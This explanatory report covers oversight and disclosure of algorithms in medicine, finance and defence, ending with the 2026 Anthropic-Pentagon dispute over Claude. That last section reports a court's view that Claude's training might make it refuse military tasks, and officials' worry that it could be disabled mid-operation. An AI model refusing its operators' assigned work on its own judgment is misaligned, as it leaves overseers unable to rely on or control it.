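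Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA has monitoring information it does not publish, so sparse publication does not mean the devices are dangerous. They cite an analysis of 950 devices in which 6% were associated with a recall, nearly half of those within a year of clearance. This does not show that fuller summaries would have prevented the recalls. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest that even a summary full of technical detail can give patients and hospitals little with which to judge fairness, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

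### Would patients rather have accuracy or an explanation?

Many experts assume that people will want explanations from medical AI. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator and health researchers in Manchester asked two citizens' juries about this, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who heard from expert witnesses and deliberated for five days.

The juries chose between three imaginary AI systems. One was right 75% of the time and explained its decisions fully, one was right 85% of the time and explained them partly, and one was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation. The juries considered them in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which people accused of minor offences to offer rehabilitation.

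*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports the results. In the stroke and kidney cases, jurors favoured accuracy over explanation. For a stroke patient, getting the right treatment quickly matters most. In the job and criminal justice cases, jurors valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. Some reasoned that a rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and that explanations help people spot bias. The results informed guidance on explaining AI decisions that the regulator published in 2020.

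Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and no one's life depended on their votes. But they sensibly distinguished between settings, whereas a general demand for "explainable AI" would treat them all alike. If a more accurate system does save more lives, they may also have made a safer choice than many professionals would have made for them.

Hospitals cannot take accuracy figures as given, as the jurors could. The figure Epic's customers had was much higher than what the Michigan researchers found. Patients can reasonably give up an explanation of each decision if someone independent has measured how often the system is right. The juries' preference is therefore no argument against telling hospitals how a tool performed and on which patients.

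### Patient records and the price of not asking

England's care.data programme also shows what can happen when health authorities leave the public out. NHS England announced it in 2013. The plan was to copy information from family doctors' records into a national database and link it with hospital records. Researchers and planners would use the data, and some companies could apply for it too. Patients were included unless they opted out.

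In January 2014 the NHS began sending every household in England a leaflet about care.data, a scheme to collect and share patients' medical records. The leaflet had no opt-out form, and many people took it for junk mail. In a BBC poll that February, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had earlier supplied hospital records to actuaries, who used them to help insurers set prices. Doctors' organisations and privacy campaigners objected, and NHS England paused the scheme within weeks. Later that year Parliament tightened the law on who could receive health data, and NHS England closed the scheme in 2016.

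The Royal Free hospital trust in London made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. From 2015 it gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to build and test Streams, an app that warns doctors about sudden kidney damage. The public learned how much data was involved when New Scientist obtained the agreement in 2016. The next year the data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law, but did not fine it. The regulator found that the trust had not properly informed patients, and that they would not have expected this use of their records.

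Streams did not use AI, and it seems to have been useful. A 2019 evaluation found that staff recognised about 97% of emergency kidney cases with the app, up from 88%, although patients' kidneys did not clearly recover better. So the failure to get patients' consent did not make the app clinically unsafe, but it harmed their privacy and damaged trust in later projects.

DeepMind had also appointed a panel of independent reviewers, who could examine its health work and publish what they found. The panel ended when Google took over the health team in 2018. The company had set up this oversight voluntarily and was free to end it. The patients had little power either. One of them sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million, and the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024.

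The NHS repeated much of the care.data mistake in 2021, when it gave patients a few weeks' notice of another plan to collect family doctors' records. More than a million people opted out in June alone, and the government postponed the plan indefinitely. Opt-outs like these can affect the quality of AI as well as research. If the people who opt out differ from those who stay in, an algorithm trained on the remaining records may work less well for the people who opted out.

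OpenSAFELY, which has a different design, did better. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere built it during the pandemic. It lets approved researchers analyse family doctors' records without seeing or removing any individual's data, and it publishes the code and a log of every analysis. In 2021 three citizens' juries compared several of the NHS's pandemic data schemes, and OpenSAFELY won the most support. Jurors accepted very large-scale use of patient data when they could see that outsiders could check it. This is only one case, and the pandemic probably made people more willing to share their data.

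### Has involving patients made care safer?

These failures show that ignoring patients can wreck a project, but not that involving them makes medical AI safer, and there is little evidence for that. Crocker and colleagues (2018) combined studies of clinical trials that patients had helped design or run, and found that involvement raised the odds of enrolment by about 16%. This helps researchers who struggle to fill their trials, but it doesn't show that involvement improves patients' health.

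There is better evidence that patients know things experts' measurements miss. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a doctor. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained an algorithm to use X-rays to predict the pain patients reported, instead of the grade a doctor would give. The standard grades accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the algorithm's predictions accounted for 43%. Many patients apparently had knee damage that the standard grades missed, and an algorithm trained to copy doctors would have missed it too.

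As with the cost algorithm, the improvement came from changing what the algorithm predicted. But the patients in this study supplied data and did not choose the question or decide how to use the answer, so the study is stronger evidence for listening to patients than for giving them power over such decisions.

To find out whether participation itself reduces harm, researchers would need to compare tools that developers built with and without patients' involvement, and count missed diagnoses, injuries or deaths. The device studies of 2025 and 2026 show outcome trials on record for three of 1,357 devices, so researchers have almost nothing to compare.

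## What does the evidence from finance show?

American lenders began scoring borrowers statistically in the middle of the twentieth century. Since the 1970s, US law has let rejected applicants learn why they were rejected, the public see data on mortgages, and bank examiners inspect the models themselves.

### Reasons for the person refused

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as sex and race. Since 1976 it has also required a lender that refuses credit to give its specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days to do this, and cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.

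A lender can use subtraction to find the reasons for a rejection if its scorecard is simple. Suppose applicants who just passed averaged 60 points for their payment record and 45 for the length of their credit history, and a rejected applicant got 30 and 40. The rejected applicant fell 30 points below the average for payment record and only 5 below for length of history, so the payment record is the main reason.

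A machine-learning model is harder to explain, because the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%:

| Applicant | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 4% |
| High card balances only | 6% |
| Missed payments only | 8% |
| Both problems | 20% |

A common method, Shapley values, starts with the applicant who has neither problem and adds the problems one at a time, in every order. If missed payments come first, they add 4 points, and high balances then add 12. If high balances come first, they add 2 points, and missed payments then add 14. On average, missed payments account for 9 of the 16 extra points and high balances for 7, so the lender's letter would list missed payments first.

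That ranking describes the model fairly but leaves out what the applicant most needs to know, which is that paying off the cards would cut the predicted risk to 8%, low enough for approval. Nobody can quickly erase a missed payment. The ranking also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Official commentary on the rules allows either people who barely passed or all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons.

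The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules, confirmed in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In effect, a lender could not lawfully refuse people credit using a model it could not explain. The CFPB (2023) added that ticking a box on its sample form was enough only if the reason ticked was specific and one of the main reasons for the decision.

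In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both documents and 65 others. The duty to give reasons remains, because the guidance only interpreted it. But in the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB said it would give low priority to enforcement against companies that departed from the old guidance.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar gap with his own wife. Federal law did not entitle either woman to an explanation, because it requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit.

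The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, and men and women with equivalent credit records had similar results. Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the credit limits, could explain every decision that the department had received a complaint about. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

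The analysis could not show whether those credit records were themselves fair. If a couple repays a mortgage together but only the husband's name is on it, only he builds a credit history from the payments. The department acknowledged that bias in credit scoring was a wider problem.

Giving each customer reasons would have prevented much of the confusion. But no number of individual letters could have shown whether the algorithm treated women worse, because that required a regulator with the power to demand data on hundreds of thousands of people.

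The public complaints changed how the bank treated its customers. Goldman raised both women's limits within days and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal. Goldman and Apple later explained more about how they set credit terms, and they started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had won approval for a card.

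### What mortgage data can reveal

Outsiders can study mortgage lending without a regulator's help because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most large lenders to disclose data on it. Since 1990, the data have included each applicant's race.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, combined these records with other loan data to compare lenders that rely on algorithms with those that rely more on people. Lenders may legitimately charge more for riskier loans, so they studied loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that cover the losses if borrowers default. The companies charge lenders a fee for this guarantee, set by a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pose the same credit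 risk to the lender, so credit risk cannot explain a racial gap in their interest rates.

On Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than others with the same risk. Across these loans and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the gap cost them more than $450 million a year. The gap at algorithmic lenders was about as large as at other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on some FHA loans. An algorithm can produce such gaps without knowing anyone's race, for example by charging more where borrowers are less likely to shop around.

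A 2019 draft of the paper put the total cost at $765 million a year and found that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40% less than lenders who met borrowers face to face. The published results do not support that finding as a general claim.

Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo offered another explanation for racial gaps in interest rates in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021). A borrower can often get a lower rate by paying a larger upfront fee. In their data on FHA loans, Black and Hispanic borrowers had higher rates but paid less upfront, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Researchers who compare only interest rates could therefore mistake a different choice of loan for discrimination.

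There is a similar dispute about who gets a mortgage at all. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, tried to explain the difference using confidential fields, including credit scores, that the public version of the data leaves out:

| Study | Could it account for credit scores and other key risks? | Unexplained gap in refusals |
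|---|---|---|
| Munnell and colleagues, on Boston in 1990 | Yes | About 8 percentage points |
| Bartlett and colleagues | No | 7 to 10 points |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Yes | 2 points for Black applicants, about 1 for Hispanic and Asian applicants |

Bhutta and colleagues think even these small gaps overstate discrimination. The gaps were close to zero at the most lenient lenders and larger at strict ones, which suggests that strict lenders were reacting to risks missing from the data. But the researchers looked only for lenders who treat identical applicants differently. Past discrimination in jobs or housing can lower someone's credit score, and a lender that applies the same rules to everyone will pass that disadvantage on.

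The public data showed a racial gap, but the fields needed to explain it are withheld to protect borrowers' privacy. The explanation therefore had to come from researchers inside the central bank.

### Did publication change lending?

Published data can also influence lenders directly. Community groups have used mortgage figures to press banks for more loans in poor areas, but the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination* notes that the effect of disclosure is difficult to separate from that of other rules.

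A similar disclosure rule for small-business loans provides better evidence, because regulators removed it for some banks. Until 2005, banks with assets above $250 million had to disclose how much they lent to small businesses in richer and poorer areas. Regulators then raised the threshold to $1 billion. *The Social Externalities of Bank Disclosure Regulation* (Kim, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) compared areas where most of the newly exempt banks stopped disclosing with areas that lost less information. In the poorer areas that lost the most information, the number of businesses fell by about 2%, or roughly three small businesses in an average postal district, and average wages fell by 1.5%.

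Kim and colleagues also read later inspection reports on some of the banks and found that the ones that had stopped disclosing lent less to small businesses in poorer areas. This is good evidence that disclosure had been influencing them. The end of disclosure may not explain the whole decline, since the same reform gave these banks a simpler inspection. In another study of the reform, Dou and Zou found that the banks that stopped disclosing had better-quality business loans and higher profits, so public pressure under the old rule may have pushed some banks into loans that did badly.

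Publishing complaints seems to have helped too. In 2015 the CFPB began publishing customers' own accounts of their problems with banks. *Does the Disclosure of Consumer Complaints Reduce Racial Disparities* (Li, 2024) found that racial gaps in interest rates, refusals and defaults then narrowed at the banks exposed by publication. Li estimates that publication saves minority borrowers $102 million in interest and helps more than 14,000 minority households get a loan each year. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its policy statement on publishing these accounts, though that does not by itself end publication.

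The federal government has since become less willing to act on such data. Under a CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking policy puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already switched to looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission, which also polices lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

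An algorithm that never receives an applicant's race will rarely leave direct evidence of intent to discriminate. Researchers may therefore keep finding racial gaps that these agencies will not pursue, although people can still sue over some mortgage decisions under the Fair Housing Act. Gaps in small-business lending will also be harder to study, because the CFPB has dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the loan data that lenders must collect from 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

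### What internal checks are meant to stop

Public data arrive months after the decisions they describe, which is far too late for some failures. In 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was installing new trading software on eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old program, and the missed server still had that program on it.

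Before trading began on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the company had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the old program started up and kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them. Engineers made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

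The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share trading, later fined Knight $12 million for its poor safeguards. A second person checking the installation, or an automatic limit on orders, would probably have prevented most of the loss.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance intended to make banks question their models before those models did damage. It called for "effective challenge" by experts who were independent of a model's developers and had enough authority to get it changed. These experts would examine a model's assumptions, test it before the bank relied on it, and then compare its predictions with what happened. Government examiners could read the experts' reports, question staff and demand repairs, but the public saw almost none of this.

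In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge but loosens the system around it:

- Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law.
- The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
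- It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".
- It leaves out software that follows fixed rules without making estimates, so it would probably not cover a program like Knight's even at a bank.

The agencies also rescinded their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. A more flexible approach could let banks concentrate on their riskiest models instead of documenting harmless ones. But the newest AI, which banks have the least experience checking, now has no specific guidance. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

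In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms were using AI, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from others. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial authorities, warned the same year that reliance on a few suppliers and similar models could make firms behave alike in a crisis. Independent experts inside each bank would struggle to detect that danger, because each bank's model could pass its own tests even if all the models made the same mistake. A supervisor that sees many banks has a better chance of detecting it.

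Supervisors can see a problem and still fail to get it fixed. In 2022 Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model, which made its risks look smaller without reducing them. A Federal Reserve review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, and that supervisors had not pushed hard enough for fixes. Customers and investors could not see those findings or add any pressure.

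On 8 March Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise money. The announcement led depositors to withdraw more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank failed.

### Should regulators publish stress tests?

This danger is central to a long dispute over stress tests, in which regulators estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, US authorities published results for the country's 19 largest bank companies and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total.

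Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied share prices around that announcement in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014). Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, but not how short. When the results came out, shares did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors had expected, so the test gave the market new information. No general run followed.

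Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra's *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014) sets out the risks of publishing the results, including that it can stop banks from sharing risk. Suppose two banks each have $6 billion of capital and one of them will lose $10 billion, but nobody knows which. Both would gain from agreeing to split the loss, since each would lose $5 billion and survive. If a regulator first reveals which bank will take the loss, the other has no reason to agree, and the unlucky bank fails.

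Publishing test results can also cause a run on a bank that would otherwise have survived. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound may still withdraw after a poor result, because other depositors have seen the same result and may withdraw first. Goldstein and Sapra add that banks may make worse decisions to look good in the test, and that traders may stop doing their own research, so that regulators learn less from market prices. They still conclude that publishing results is beneficial overall, as long as regulators choose carefully what to disclose.

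The American test had the advantage that a bad result did not mean a bank would fail, because the government had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. Europe's 2010 test shows that results must also be believable. It found a total shortfall of only €3.5 billion and passed Ireland's two largest banks. Months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

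An unfavorable report can cause a run that makes a bank fail, even if the report is wrong. An unfavorable risk report on an AI model does not increase the danger from AI unless it contains details that attackers can use or spurs on a rival developer. Bank runs are therefore a weak reason for AI developers to keep their risk assessments secret.

Regulators must also decide how much to reveal about the stress test itself. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them. Outsiders could find errors in the models, but banks could also buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, much as surgeons improved their published death rates by avoiding the sickest patients.

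### What public comments achieve

The public has almost no direct part in these decisions. No citizens' assembly sets how much capital a bank must hold, and most people can formally take part only by sending written comments on a proposed rule.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its plan to end disparate-impact liability, most of them opposed. It adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Community groups had also almost unanimously opposed the 2005 change to small-business loan disclosure, warning that banks would cut back in poorer areas. Regulators made the change anyway, and Kim and colleagues later found largely the effect the groups had predicted.

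Companies can make their case to regulators outside a public consultation. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec studied the early consultation on the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. Most of the roughly 8,000 public letters were copies of a form letter, and an agency may reasonably give one good argument more weight than thousands of identical ones. But financial companies and their representatives dominated private meetings with regulators.

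Comments can have more effect in court, because a judge can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer serious objections. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community group sued in October 2026 to overturn the disparate-impact rule. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the lawsuit as the second such case.

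Community groups have had more influence over bank mergers, which need regulators' approval. The groups have no vote, but they can formally object, using published mortgage data to argue that a bank neglects poorer areas. An objection can delay the merger, which costs the bank money, and some banks have responded by promising billions of dollars in new loans.

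## What does the evidence from defence show?

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had misclassified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to trust that classification. Unlike a lender's misjudgement of an applicant, this mistake could not be reversed.

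Britain's Ministry of Defence published its findings the following year. But armed forces can lawfully keep most such information secret, and they often have good reason to, because an enemy that knows how a weapon fails can try to make it fail. Defence is the hardest test of the claim that openness reduces risk, because errors kill people, the public has little right to know about them, and hostile states can read anything the public can.

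### Two black boxes

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) describes what happens when secretive institutions adopt AI that is hard to understand. The outer box is the official secrecy that hides what an army or spy agency is doing, and the inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning may be unclear even to the officials who use it. A senator with a security clearance could read every document about a targeting system and still not know why it picked a particular house as a target.

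Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, reviews the book's argument in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025). Legislators may not learn that AI contributed to civilian deaths or to a mistaken intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it.

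Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk military AI, as it already does for covert operations, and to ban AI from nuclear command and control. Patel thinks reports would help but doubts that the rules for covert operations suit AI. A covert operation is a separate event that an agency can report, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. Congress would have to define which of the system's decisions agencies must report, and might lack the expertise to judge them.

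Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" towards the public about why and how the military uses AI. Patel is not optimistic, but offers some evidence that agencies could disclose more. Congress required the government to review major rulings of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance for possible release. The released rulings, though partly redacted, showed the public how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the rules.

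### When inspections help an attacker

Openness between rival states raises a different problem because it may make them easier to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. A state could let inspectors in to prove its honesty, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this. But inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to attack the site.

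A simplified version of their model, with invented figures, shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose peace is worth 100 points to two states together. Without an agreement, the state that would inspect can expect 55 and the state that might arm 25, because an arms race or war destroys the other 20. If the second state arms secretly, it loses 1 point and has a 10% chance of succeeding and gaining 60, so cheating is worth 5 points on average.

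An agreement can deter the second state from cheating by giving it a reward that it loses if caught. Suppose inspectors detect 30% of attempts that have not yet succeeded. Successful attempts always become known, so 37% of all attempts are discovered, and the reward must be at least 13.5 points. That leaves the inspecting state with at most 61.5 points. If inspectors detected only 5%, the reward would have to exceed 34 points, more than the 20 the agreement saves.

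So the inspectors need good access. But if what they learn makes a surprise attack worth 65 points to their government, that government will do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The other state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

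AI is more like Iraq's laboratories than a battleship because it is hard to assess from a distance. A satellite photograph can show a drone but not how much its software decides without a human. Inspecting the software could reveal what the drone recognises and therefore how to fool it. The same AI may also have civilian uses, a complication that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines for technology in general.

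Agreements are still possible. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself, and the superpowers accepted inspections in the few cases where inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side was complying. States have also managed to control arms when relations were tense, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks.

The argument also justifies only limited secrecy. In the models of AI races, a rival uses information to decide how fast to go, while in defence it can use information to attack. Neither danger gives a government much reason to hide a weapon from its own legislature or to conceal how many civilians it has killed.

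### What remains of the American rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". Senior officials must also review many such weapons before development and again before use.

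It is unclear whether this review has ever stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps none had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review, as they can in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon repeatedly over several months how the updated review was going and got no answer.

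Congress has since closed part of this gap. Under a provision summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must notify legislators within 30 days of waiving the directive, describe the weapon and explain why it granted the waiver, but it does not have to tell the public.

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says the Pentagon had 90 days for the rewrite and describes continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. There was still no public sign of a new version in early December.

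The Pentagon is speeding up its work on autonomous weapons. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

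The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, came closest to public participation in 2018 and 2019, when it held public listening sessions before drafting five ethical principles for military AI. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020, promising that its AI would be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In the "Responsible AI" section of a January 2026 memo, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The memo also required every contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use".

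| Check | Who sees the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | Under revision |
| Ethical principles | The public can read them, but not check compliance | Practical force unclear since the January memo |
| Notices of waivers | Congress | Required by law |
| Inspector general | Congress and, in part, the public | Weaker since the dismissals of 2025 |
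| Public inventories of government AI | The public | The Pentagon is exempt |
| Internal inventories of high-impact security AI | The agencies themselves | Ordered in 2024, current status unclear |

Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside government departments. In January 2025, Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them. That May, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the office that oversees independent testing of new weapons by about half. Weakening this oversight matters more in defence than elsewhere because outsiders cannot run their own tests the way the Michigan researchers did with the sepsis alarm.

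Senators want to put some of the directive's rules into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would require human judgement in the use of force and make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. It does not specify what this judgement would involve.

### Telling Congress or telling everyone

These proposals would avoid much of the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, because they would inform elected representatives without informing the enemy. But secret oversight has a mixed record.

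From 2006, a secret court let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme, which continued for years. Senator Ron Wyden objected to it but could not tell voters what it was. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the details to the press. An independent federal board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and in 2015 Congress voted to end bulk collection. Legislators had the information and the legal power to act all along, but most did so only once the public knew.

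Public disclosure can be dangerous too. In June 1943 Congressman Andrew May returned from a tour of the Pacific and told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too near the surface. The admiral in charge of the submarines later estimated that the remark had led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 lives. Nobody has shown that the Japanese changed their depth-charge settings because of it, but commanders' hesitation to brief politicians is understandable.

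A legislature can reduce both problems by publishing its conclusions without the technical details. For instance, it could say that it found a weapon unreliable in cities without saying what causes the errors.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Public exposure has changed what some technology companies do for militaries. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use AI to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google worked on it quietly until the press found out in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

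The staff had won, but the project went on without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and Microsoft, Amazon and others also contributed. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

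The protest changed Google's conduct for several years but probably did little to slow the technology. Whether it made anyone safer depends on how Palantir's version of Maven compares with what Google would have built, which outsiders cannot judge. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one army corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and far less often in snow. These figures help in deciding how far to trust the system, but they don't show whether it has led to fewer or more deaths.

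### Lavender, and what the army said

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army had used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said it scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. The army knew from a sample that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, yet officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each one before approving a strike. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

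The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The two accounts conflict on how much checking took place. Only the army's logs, which it has not published, could settle this.

The officers also said that the army had allowed strikes likely to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army denied having such a policy. If the officers were right, many of the deaths resulted from a limit that commanders chose, and even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have prevented them. A disclosure rule that covered only the software would not have revealed that limit.

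The report alarmed the UN secretary-general, but there is no public evidence that the army changed its targeting as a result. A later investigation had a clearer effect, although, as with Maven, it influenced a supplier more than the military. In August 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. After a review, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the next month. The Guardian's sources said that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon instead.

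### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a supplier itself, Anthropic, refused to allow the Pentagon all lawful uses of its model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. After the Pentagon made its request in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans.

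The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

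Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. They reached opposite conclusions:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Is Claude a risk? | No more than any other opaque AI model | Yes, because its training may make it refuse military tasks |
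| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, the penalties came first | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to reply |

The California court relied heavily on the Pentagon's own conduct in concluding that the facts did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Officials had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot access or alter a model once the military has it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", and the government kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

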